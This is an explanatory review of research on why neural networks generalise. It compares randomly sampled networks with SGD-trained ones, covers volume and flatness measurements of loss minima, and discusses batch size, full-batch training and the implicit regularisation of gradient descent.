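Only SGD benefited from greater width, so Peleg and Hein attribute the gain to the optimiser. They found that SGD moved the decision boundary further from the training images in wider networks. Even the narrowest network did well on new images when trained on 400 examples, so good weights existed at every width, but SGD didn't find them from the smaller training sets. At least in these tests, the performance of randomly sampled networks didn't fall to chance as width increased, whereas it provably does in some matrix factorisation models.

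Depth had the opposite effect. The experiment started with a LeNet with five layers and 4,753 weights and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer, ending with a network with two layers and 198 weights. Sampled networks always did worse with more layers. Networks trained with SGD did the same or worse, depending on the task. Extra layers did not hurt them at telling zeros from sevens, for example, but did on harder pairs such as threes and fives. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set by chance.

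Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, because both methods responded similarly. Extra layers help random sampling in the depth theorem of Alexander and colleagues, but it concerns linear networks and a rank-one target, which very deep random networks already resemble. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that it would help sampled networks too if there were enough data, but Guess and Check is too slow to test this.

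### How to count networks too rare to find by guessing

Wang-Landau sampling, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy level, can estimate volumes far too small for Guess and Check. Suppose a network has N weights, each +1 or −1, so that there are 2ᴺ possible networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of these that get A training examples and Q test examples right. If we knew g for networks with perfect training accuracy, we would know the test accuracy that most of them have.

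The algorithm moves through the networks at random but limits its time among the common kinds. Suppose there are a million networks with 70% test accuracy for every one with 80%. An ordinary random walk would spend a million times as long among the first kind. But if the walk accepts every move from 70% to 80% and only one in a million of the moves back, it spends equal time at both. We don't know the ratio in advance, so the algorithm adjusts its estimates until it visits both kinds equally often.

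1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1 and a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, which makes the walk less likely to return there, and count one visit.
5. When the least visited pair has more than about 80% of the average number of visits, set the counts back to zero, replace f by √f and carry on. Stop when f is very close to 1.

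The estimates are correct only relative to each other, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy. The walk uses the test labels at every step, so it is a way to measure the landscape, not to train a network. For weights that can take any value in a range, the algorithm estimates volumes instead of numbers of networks.

### Random networks that matched or beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. They restricted each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width, and estimated the volume of weights at every combination of training loss and test performance. The "entropy" in the title is physicists' term for the logarithm of such a volume. At each level of training loss, they compared the typical test performance of random weights with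 the average over many SGD runs, for which they had tuned the step size and batch size.

The smallest networks were sampled with a random walk that changes one weight at a time. Larger ones were sampled with a method from molecular simulation, which treats the weights as positions of atoms and the training loss as the atoms' energy, and moves all the weights at once.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical random network compared with SGD at the same training loss |
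|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better in all eight comparisons |
| Predicting house prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | About 76% accuracy against 68% |
| Telling deer from frogs in CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

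The polymer task used a language model that others had already trained on about 5 million formulas. Yang and colleagues left that model unchanged and sampled only the small network that turns its output into a prediction, so the result doesn't show that random weights can produce a good language model.

The researchers checked the result for digits with an ordinary low-temperature simulation, in which the weights drift without the corrections that even out the visits. Test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. It rose even when they compared only moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the falling loss can't explain all of the improvement. The weights were drifting towards the larger region, where networks generalised better. The same group has since applied the method to networks that start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

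The advantage of randomly sampled networks over trained ones shrank as the networks got wider. Yang and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a task of predicting a number for each point in a spiral pattern, with 250 training examples and networks of about 1,000 to 1 million weights. The random networks did better at a width of 30 but no better at a width of 1,000. For this task, they were compared with networks trained by Adam, because SGD did much worse. In wider networks, the advantage also nearly vanished on the house-price task and disappeared on the polymer task. On the digit task, it was clearest in the narrowest network.

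This fits well with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improves with width while random networks stay about the same. In a very narrow network, SGD may have trouble finding good solutions. The digit network had only 362 weights for 250 images in ten classes, and SGD's 68% is a low score to beat. In later experiments by Pakman and colleagues, SGD reached 78% with 300 digits and a much larger network, even though the network's weights could only be +1 or −1.

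Two networks with the same training loss can also have weights of very different sizes, and so very different margins, which is why Peleg and Hein rescaled the loss. Yang and colleagues kept the random weights within a fixed range but did not rescale the loss, so differing margins could explain part of the difference in test performance.

### Whether the amount of training data explains the conflict

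Pakman and colleagues suggest that both results are right, but for different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples in their main comparisons, while most of Yang and colleagues' training sets were much larger. Random sampling might do badly with little data and catch up as the training set grows.

To test this, they applied Wang-Landau sampling to three networks with weights of +1 and −1. The base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there are about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible networks. The deeper model has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images, spread evenly over the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

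They divided the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate random walk in each, and let neighbouring walks occasionally exchange networks. They counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range about 10 percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, the runs with 300 and 600 images took 11 to 27 days.

Each cell gives three test accuracies in percent, first for the typical random network that fits all the training images, then for full-batch training, and then for small-batch training.

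| Training images | Base model | Deeper model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
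| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base model on MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 images to 6.7 with 600. All 12 gaps, with full or small batches, were smaller at 300 images than at 30, but 4 of them grew between 300 and 600. On MNIST, the deeper model's lead over random sampling rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points with full batches and from 6.5 to 7.1 with small ones. On Fashion-MNIST, small-batch training's lead rose by about a point for the base model and by 0.7 for the deeper one. These increases could be noise, since the accuracy of trained networks often varied by several points between runs.

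A shrinking gap in percentage points is partly inevitable, because two accuracies can't stay far apart if both approach 100%. Dividing the error rate of random sampling by that of full-batch training avoids this problem, and the trend in this ratio depends on the data set.

| Error of random sampling divided by error of full-batch training | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
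| MNIST, base model | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper model | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider model | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base model | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper model | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider model | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random sampling caught up by this measure too. On MNIST it fell further behind full-batch training. With 600 images, full-batch training made fewer than half as many errors as random sampling in the base and wider models. Comparing with small-batch training instead lowers the ratio for the base model on MNIST from 1.62 to 1.37, because small batches did worse than full batches there. They did worse in 16 of the 18 cases in the table of accuracies.

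The amount of data can't fully explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues found that random networks did much better than SGD with only 40 training points, while Peleg and Hein found the opposite with 32. Pakman and colleagues found that trained networks did better in every case, even with 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues found an advantage for random networks with 250. Width probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In five of six cases, small-batch training's lead over random sampling was larger in the wider model than in the base model.

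Random networks also improved with width in five of the six cases, usually by 1 to 2 points, whereas Peleg and Hein had seen little such improvement. The effect of depth on random networks was mixed. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and data sets.

It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary networks. The weights could only be +1 or −1, and the trained networks used BinaryConnect, a method that stores an ordinary number for each weight but runs the network with only its sign. Adam, not plain SGD, updated those numbers. The networks were small, and the largest training set had 600 images, 1% of the full MNIST training set. The difference might keep shrinking until it disappears, or it might level off first. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits suggests that it would disappear, but they relied on an infinitely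 wide network for the random sampling.

A theorem by Madhow and Wang supports the idea that random sampling improves with data. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can compute the true answers almost exactly. Draw the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from those that fit n training examples. Then the share of new inputs on which the larger network is noticeably wrong is, with high probability, at most about

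wdWD/n,

apart from constants and logarithms. The proof extends the argument of Buzaglo and colleagues that a large network can contain a small one in very many ways. If weights can take any value, exact copies of the small network have no volume, so Madhow and Wang show that all of its weights can shift slightly without changing its answers much. Small shifts can grow from layer to layer, so the general bound gets worse with the depth d.

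The theorem requires far more data than any of the Guess and Check experiments used. If the small network has width 5 and depth 3 and the large one has width 100 and depth 5, wdWD is 7,500, and the bound is useless unless the number of examples is well above that. The theorem is therefore compatible with poor results for random sampling on 16 or 600 images, and it can't be used to predict when the difference from SGD should become small.

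### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Pakman and colleagues found that random networks that fit the training data varied less in test accuracy as the training set grew. With 30 training images, their accuracy could differ a good deal, while with 600 nearly all of them had about the same accuracy. They interpret this as probability concentrating on a small set of functions that are both simple and compatible with the data, which fits their view that large volume is a consequence of simplicity bias.

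An experiment by Teney and colleagues supports this order of explanation. They reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues after replacing cross-entropy with squared error. But when they replaced the network with their sine-wave architecture, which has no preference for simple functions, random weights that fit the training data no longer generalised. They therefore consider the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading, because generalisation depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions.

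## Measured volumes of individual minima

Guess and Check only works with tiny training sets. Researchers can also test the volume hypothesis by measuring the low-loss region around a trained network. This works for networks with millions of weights, but it gives only the local volume of one minimum, not the number of similar minima.

### Measuring a region by walking out of it

The usual method has four steps.

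1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the training loss passes a threshold, such as 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for several hundred directions. Raise each distance to the power N, where N is the number of weights, and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1.

With two weights, this is like measuring the area of an irregular pie from the lengths of thin slices. A slice twice as long has four times the area, so one squares the lengths before averaging them. The method misses any part of the region that a straight line from the minimum cannot reach without crossing the threshold.

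When a network has many weights, the longest distance determines almost the entire result. With 270,000 weights, a distance 1% longer than another counts more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ times as much.

Even the longest of 500 distances is usually far too short to give the right volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short axes limit how far a walk can go, so nearly every walk ends after about 1.4 units. But the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball with a radius of √(1 × 10), or about 3.2. A typical walk therefore gives a volume that is too small by a factor of more than 10³⁵¹, and taking the longest of 500 walks corrects only a small part of this error.

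Scherlis and Belrose show that the estimate is typically too low whenever the axes have different lengths. The square of a typical distance is close to the harmonic mean of the squared axis lengths, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger. The estimator is still correct on average because a direction almost parallel to the long axes would give an enormous result, but such directions are so rare that nobody draws one in practice. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, so large overestimates are very unlikely and one can treat the result as a lower bound.

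This also makes minima harder to compare. A ball of radius 2 would have a larger estimated volume than the ellipsoid in the example, although its true volume is much smaller. A ranking of minima by estimated volume is reliable only if their regions have similar shapes or the differences are very large.

### Minima trained to fail on new data

Ordinary training rarely produces badly overfitted minima, so researchers have to create them for comparison. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, trained networks to fit both a normal training set and a second set with deliberately wrong labels. These networks classified the normal training set correctly but did badly on test data. The researchers could produce minima with a wide range of test accuracies by varying the size and weight of the second set.

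The smaller experiments used a convolutional network with 3,781 weights and 512 training images, either MNIST digits or house numbers from SVHN, a collection of street photographs. The rest of the training images received wrong labels. The larger experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights.

Wu and colleagues estimated volumes from the curvature of the loss instead of walking in random directions. If the loss rises by λs²/2 at a distance s from the minimum, it reaches a threshold c at s = √(2c/λ), so a larger curvature λ means a narrower region. For the small network they multiplied the largest curvatures, and for ResNet-32 they estimated the overall magnitude of the matrix of second derivatives. The overfitted minima were much sharper by both measures, but the product of curvatures hardly distinguished minima with similar test accuracy.

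They conclude that the basins of attraction of good minima, meaning the starting points from which training reaches them, fill almost all of weight space. Their direct evidence is that training from four different distributions of random weights always reached good minima. This nearly restates the fact they want to explain. The curvature measurements are additional evidence, but they describe only the region next to a minimum, not its basin of attraction.

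Huang and colleagues made their bad minima slightly differently, by penalising correct answers on a set of extra examples. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class, and the loss on the extra examples was −log(1 − p). They trained two ResNet-18 networks on SVHN with the same initial weights and settings, apart from the penalty. Both networks had 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% with ordinary training and 28.2% with the penalty.

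The volumes were measured with 3,000 random directions and a threshold of 0.1. On SVHN, good minima had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of bad ones. Across 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10, a good region only about 9% wider in each direction would produce that ratio. Volumes also fell steadily as the penalty increased and test accuracy declined.

Bad minima were easy to find if one looked for them. On the swiss roll, a toy task with two classes of points arranged in spirals, the penalised training started from points along the path of an ordinary SGD run. Near every starting point it found a minimum with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy.

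Plots of the swiss roll networks suggest why the good minima are flatter. A small change to the weights slightly shifts the boundary between the classes. In the good network the boundary is far from the training points, so a small shift doesn't change how any of them are classified. In the bad network many points lie on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a small shift puts them on the wrong side of the boundary.

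Huang and colleagues then designed a task where the sensible solution is sharp. The two classes formed rings around a common centre, and a circular boundary could separate them. The network learned the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide, but when the gap was narrow it learned irregular boundaries that picked out the points of one class and stayed away from the more numerous points of the other. The volume hypothesis predicts this, since a circle in the narrow gap would pass very close to many points. But gradient descent's preference for wide margins, which Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, could produce the same result.

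### A better estimate, and the chance of drawing a language model at random

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by drawing flat directions more often than steep ones and then correcting for the uneven draw. For the ellipsoid with axes of 1 and 10, stretching every random direction tenfold along the long axes would give the exact volume each time. In a real network the flat directions are unknown, but they can be estimated from the running averages of squared gradients kept by the optimiser Adam, which tend to be small for weights that hardly affect the loss. Because large overestimates are very unlikely, the method that gives the largest volume is also the most accurate. In a network with 4,810 weights, using the full matrix of second derivatives hardly helped, although in theory it should work best, while using only its diagonal helped a lot. Scherlis and Belrose could not explain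 this, and they don't know how far their best estimates are from the true volumes.

They also replace ordinary volume, which is often infinite, with probability under the Gaussian prior used for initialisation. In one of their data sets, of small handwritten digits, some pixels are always blank, so changing the weights attached to them by any amount has no effect.

Their third change is to define the region as the set of networks whose predictions differ from the original network's by an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. This requirement is stricter than low training loss. In their main experiments they check it on held-out data, which excludes networks that fit the training set equally well but give different answers elsewhere. The result measures how precisely one has to set the weights to get this network's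 behaviour, so its connection to the volume hypothesis is less direct.

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, and used the penalty method to make an overfitted version. At the end of training, the overfitted network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, with or without the correction for flat directions. For much of the run, however, its volume was larger. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the penalised extra examples diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that the penalty at first only slowed learning, and that a network which has learned less has a larger volume.

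Their largest example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that the probability of drawing a network that behaves like it from its initialisation distribution is

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. This is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. It comes to nearly 12 zeros per weight. They compared predictions on 20 passages of text, with 10,926 tokens in total.

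Such a tiny probability isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, which depends on how volumes compare with each other. For two regions A and B of low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds of ending in A rather than B into two factors:

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

The density is how much more often training ends at a typical point in the region than a random draw would. Under one version of the volume hypothesis, volume matters more than density. If region A had 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of region B, training would have to favour points in B by the same factor to make the two equally likely. But this would settle the question only if A included all the good minima and B all the bad ones, and these experiments measure one minimum at a time.

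### More correct data also leads to smaller minima

The overfitted networks in these experiments had to produce specified outputs on extra examples, which might shrink their regions even if those outputs were correct. Fan and colleagues therefore compared minima from training sets of different sizes, all with correct labels. For example, they trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, and measured both regions using only the loss on the 60 digits. Both networks fit those digits, so both are minima of the same loss.

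The network trained on 60 digits had the larger region, although its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other network. Random walks from the first network went further than any from the second. The results were similar for CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions and a loss threshold of 0.1, and trained most networks with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They found the same pattern with plain SGD, convolutional networks and a threshold of 0.01.

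Huang and colleagues' explanation for flatness could apply here too. A boundary that has to avoid only 60 points can stay far from all of them. With 60,000 points to separate, it will probably pass closer to some of the original 60.

This result contradicts the idea that flatter minima always generalise better, but it fits the volume hypothesis. The minimum with 97.7% test accuracy also fits the 60 digits, yet training on those digits alone never finds it, as expected if it occupies very little volume. Adding more digits to the training set shrinks or eliminates the low-loss regions around the minima that used to be large, because those minima misclassify some of the new digits. The better minima shrink less and become large by comparison. Volume would then explain both why networks generalise and why they generalise poorly from little data.

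Fan and colleagues also measured each minimum on the data that produced it. In the image tasks, the longest distance r_max followed a power law,

r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. It held from 0.1% to 100% of the data.

| Task and network | α | r_max after a tenfold increase in data | Test accuracy with all data (%) | Test accuracy with 0.1% of data (%) |
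|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 66% of its former length | 97.7 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 82% | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 46% | 52.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 58% | 75.5 | 23.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 42% | 88.2 | 63.9 |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so shrinking a region to 66% of its size in every direction divides its volume by about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. Regions shrank more slowly in the convolutional networks, which also generalised better. A possible reason is that their solutions for small training sets are already closer to those for large ones, so new data changes them less. The exact exponents should be given little weight because they depend on the loss threshold. For the fully connected MNIST network, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α from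 −0.18 to −0.26.

Fan and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with 6,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding only about 3% of wrongly labelled examples made the minima noticeably smaller, and adding the same number of correctly labelled examples seems to shrink them less. So wrong labels had an effect of their own, although part of the difference in volume in the earlier results probably came from having more examples to fit.

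Two tasks broke the pattern, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. The threshold for modular arithmetic was 0.01, because typical losses were much lower. With enough training data, the minimum that training found was sometimes smaller in volume than minima from even larger training sets, measured on the same data. Under the simplest version of the volume hypothesis, training should have found one of those larger and better minima instead.

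Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller minima may fill more space in total because there are so many of them. The hypothesis allows this, but they didn't count the minima, so the explanation is untested. They also note that on these tasks the volumes differed about as much between random starts as between training sets, which makes the ranking uncertain. If either large or small minima can fit the hypothesis, depending on how many there are, measurements of individual minima can't refute it. Only measurements of total volume can, and researchers have estimated that directly only for small networks and training sets.

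When the training set was fixed, flatter minima tended to generalise better. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, found minima with larger volumes than AdamW did in these experiments and slightly improved test accuracy. Flatness may therefore be useful for choosing between networks trained on the same data, but misleading for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

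### Sharp and flat copies of the same network

A more basic problem is that a sharp minimum and a flat minimum can represent the same function. For example, a model with two weights and output w₁w₂x, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the output x for every input x, so they generalise equally well. Adding 0.1 to w₂ at (1, 1) changes the output for x = 1 to 1.1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.01. The same change at (10, 0.1) raises the output to 2 and the loss to 1, which is a hundred times as high.

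Dinh and colleagues prove that, in any network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, one can multiply the weights in one layer and divide those in the other by the same number to make a minimum with non-zero curvature as sharp as one likes, without changing the function. One therefore can't conclude from sharpness measured by curvature that a network will generalise badly. Wu and colleagues, whose measure is based on curvature, reply that training starts with weights near zero and usually keeps them small, so it doesn't reach such extreme rescalings.

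In the two-weight model, volume is more robust to rescaling than curvature is. At (10, 0.1) the region is ten times as long in one direction and a tenth as wide in the other, and Fan and colleagues calculate that the area reachable by straight walks stays exactly the same. This holds only because both layers have the same number of weights. According to a formula by Dinh and colleagues, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α changes volumes by a factor of α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the layers. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without changing the function.

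Fan and colleagues deal with this by scaling each random step in proportion to the size of the weights it changes. Scherlis and Belrose use a prior, under which two sets of weights that compute the same function can still have different local volumes. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) constructs a measure of flatness that stays the same when whole layers are rescaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual units can still change some of the proposed measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

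### Flattest minima that memorise

The rescaling argument proves that sharp minima can generalise well, but it leaves open whether the flattest minima always do. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that this depends on small details of the architecture.

Each input in the task is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The training set has 100 examples. The networks have one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Sharpness here is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

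If the units have no biases (adjustable constants that a network adds to each unit's input), every flattest minimum generalises, provided there are enough examples. With biases, one of the flattest minima memorises the training set. It has one hidden unit per training example, whose bias lets only that example activate it. The network outputs 0 on every unseen example, so it gets them all wrong. Another minimum is exactly as flat but always right, and uses only four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs.

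The two minima are equally flat because each training example activates exactly one unit in both networks. For squared error, an example's contribution to the sharpness is proportional to the squared gradient of the network's output. If the active unit has activation h and outgoing weight v, the squared gradient is 31v² + h², where 31 is the number of inputs plus one for the bias. The output vh must be +1 or −1, so this sum is at least 2√31, or about 11.1. Both networks reach this lower bound on every example, so the memorising network is no sharper than the other by this measure.

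Wen and colleagues then trained such networks with SAM, using one example per step, which in theory favours minima with a small sum of curvatures.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for certain training sets | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

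In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but did far worse on new examples, and its test accuracy started to fall after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, memorising minima are again among the flattest, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to that minimum, but Wen and colleagues don't know what it was.

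These results are less of a problem for the volume hypothesis than for the idea that flatness guarantees generalisation. Volume depends on the product of the curvatures, which can be very different for two minima whose curvatures have the same sum. In the memorising network, every training example constrains a different unit, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions. For a given sum, this gives the largest possible product and hence the smallest volume. In the network with four active units, many examples constrain the same unit and their effects overlap, which concentrates the curvature in fewer directions. The solution that generalises should therefore have the larger volume close to the minimum, even though both solutions are equally flat by the measure that SAM reduces.

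## Training without mini-batch noise, and the effect of step size

Unlike ideal continuous gradient descent, SGD uses random batches and takes steps of finite size. In linear regression, neither difference changes where training ends, but both can in networks with more than one layer. Many researchers have argued that the random batches steer training towards minima that generalise. One test is to make the batches larger and see whether the networks generalise worse.

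### Larger batches and fewer steps

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was always above 98%. Large batches gave lower test accuracy for all six networks, by 0.2 percentage points for one trained on MNIST digits and by 5.3 for one trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Test accuracy levelled off instead of peaking and then falling, so early stopping would not have helped.

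The large-batch minima were also much sharper. Keskar and colleagues scored sharpness by searching a tiny box around each minimum for the largest rise in training loss. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the score was about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. They concluded that the noise from small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while with large batches the weights stay near the first minimum they reach.

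But batch size also changes the number of steps in each pass through the data. With 50,000 photographs, a pass takes 10 steps in batches of 5,000 and about 195 in batches of 256. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the last network in the table) and removed the differences one at a time. Each column to the right of "Large batches" adds a change and keeps the earlier ones. The figures are percentage accuracies on held-out images.

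| Network and data | Small batches | Large batches | Longer steps | Normalisation over groups of 128 | As many steps as with small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.4 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
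| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

When large-batch runs took as many steps as small-batch runs, they did as well or slightly better on five networks and 0.1 points worse on the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues also found that a long phase of large steps kept improving networks after their validation error had stopped changing, though the benefit appeared only once the step size was reduced. Keskar and colleagues may therefore have ended their large-batch runs too early by stopping when the loss levelled off.

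This experiment shows that large batches need not harm generalisation, but it doesn't show whether SGD needs noise. The random part of a step has a variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size. Hoffer and colleagues multiplied the step size by √32 when they made the batches 32 times as large, so that the noise would stay equally strong. Testing whether SGD needs noise at all requires training without it.

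### All of CIFAR-10 at every step

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. Their baseline was a well-tuned SGD run with batches of 128, momentum, weight decay, and random crops and flips. They kept these regularisers in the full-batch runs. Batch normalisation used fixed blocks of 128 images, so it added no randomness.

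| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

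Most of the 20-point gap arose because full-batch training was unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, and because 300 steps were too few. It had little to do with a preference among minima. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit without changing its direction, brought the training loss to about the level SGD reaches. The gap was then less than 2 points, even though the network was trained without mini-batch noise or a substitute for it.

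The explicit regulariser that closed the remaining gap was

(η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the blocks B,

where L_B is the loss on one block. It favours weights at which the gradient is small on every block separately, and not just on the whole training set. The blocks never changed during training. Geiping and colleagues estimated the penalty's gradient by computing each block's gradient twice, at the current weights and a tiny distance further along. Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only to 95.81%, within the variation between runs, as one would expect if SGD already has this preference.

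Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient was a poor substitute for small batches. One kind of noise raised the baseline from 75.42% to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%. SGD still reached 95.25% when it went through the same batches in the same order in every epoch, so small batches helped even without randomness.

Because the crops and flips in the main experiment were still random, Geiping and colleagues also trained on ten altered copies of each photograph, fixed in advance. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD. Without any altered copies, it reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with twice the step size. Doubling SGD's step size changed accuracy more here than removing the mini-batch noise did.

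These results refute the claim that networks need random batches to generalise, at least for image networks of this kind. Gradient descent may still have a useful bias, because the penalty was designed to imitate one. Full-batch training also remains impractical, since it needed ten times as many passes through the data and the penalty added computation to each pass.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

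*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) derived the full-batch formula for the penalty by comparing gradient descent with *gradient flow*, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. Let g be the gradient ∇L at the current weights and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

1. A gradient descent step moves the weights by −ηg.
2. Gradient flow over a time η moves them by about −ηg + (η²/2)Hg, because the gradient changes along the way.
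3. The step therefore differs from the flow by −(η²/2)Hg. Adding −(η/2)Hg to the flow's velocity makes up the difference over the time η.
4. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so (η/2)Hg is the gradient of (η/4)‖g‖².

Gradient descent therefore approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

For the loss w²/2 and a step of 0.1 from w = 1, gradient descent moves to 0.9, gradient flow on the original loss moves to 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss moves to 0.9003. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same comparison to recover the size of the penalty from a single full-batch step.

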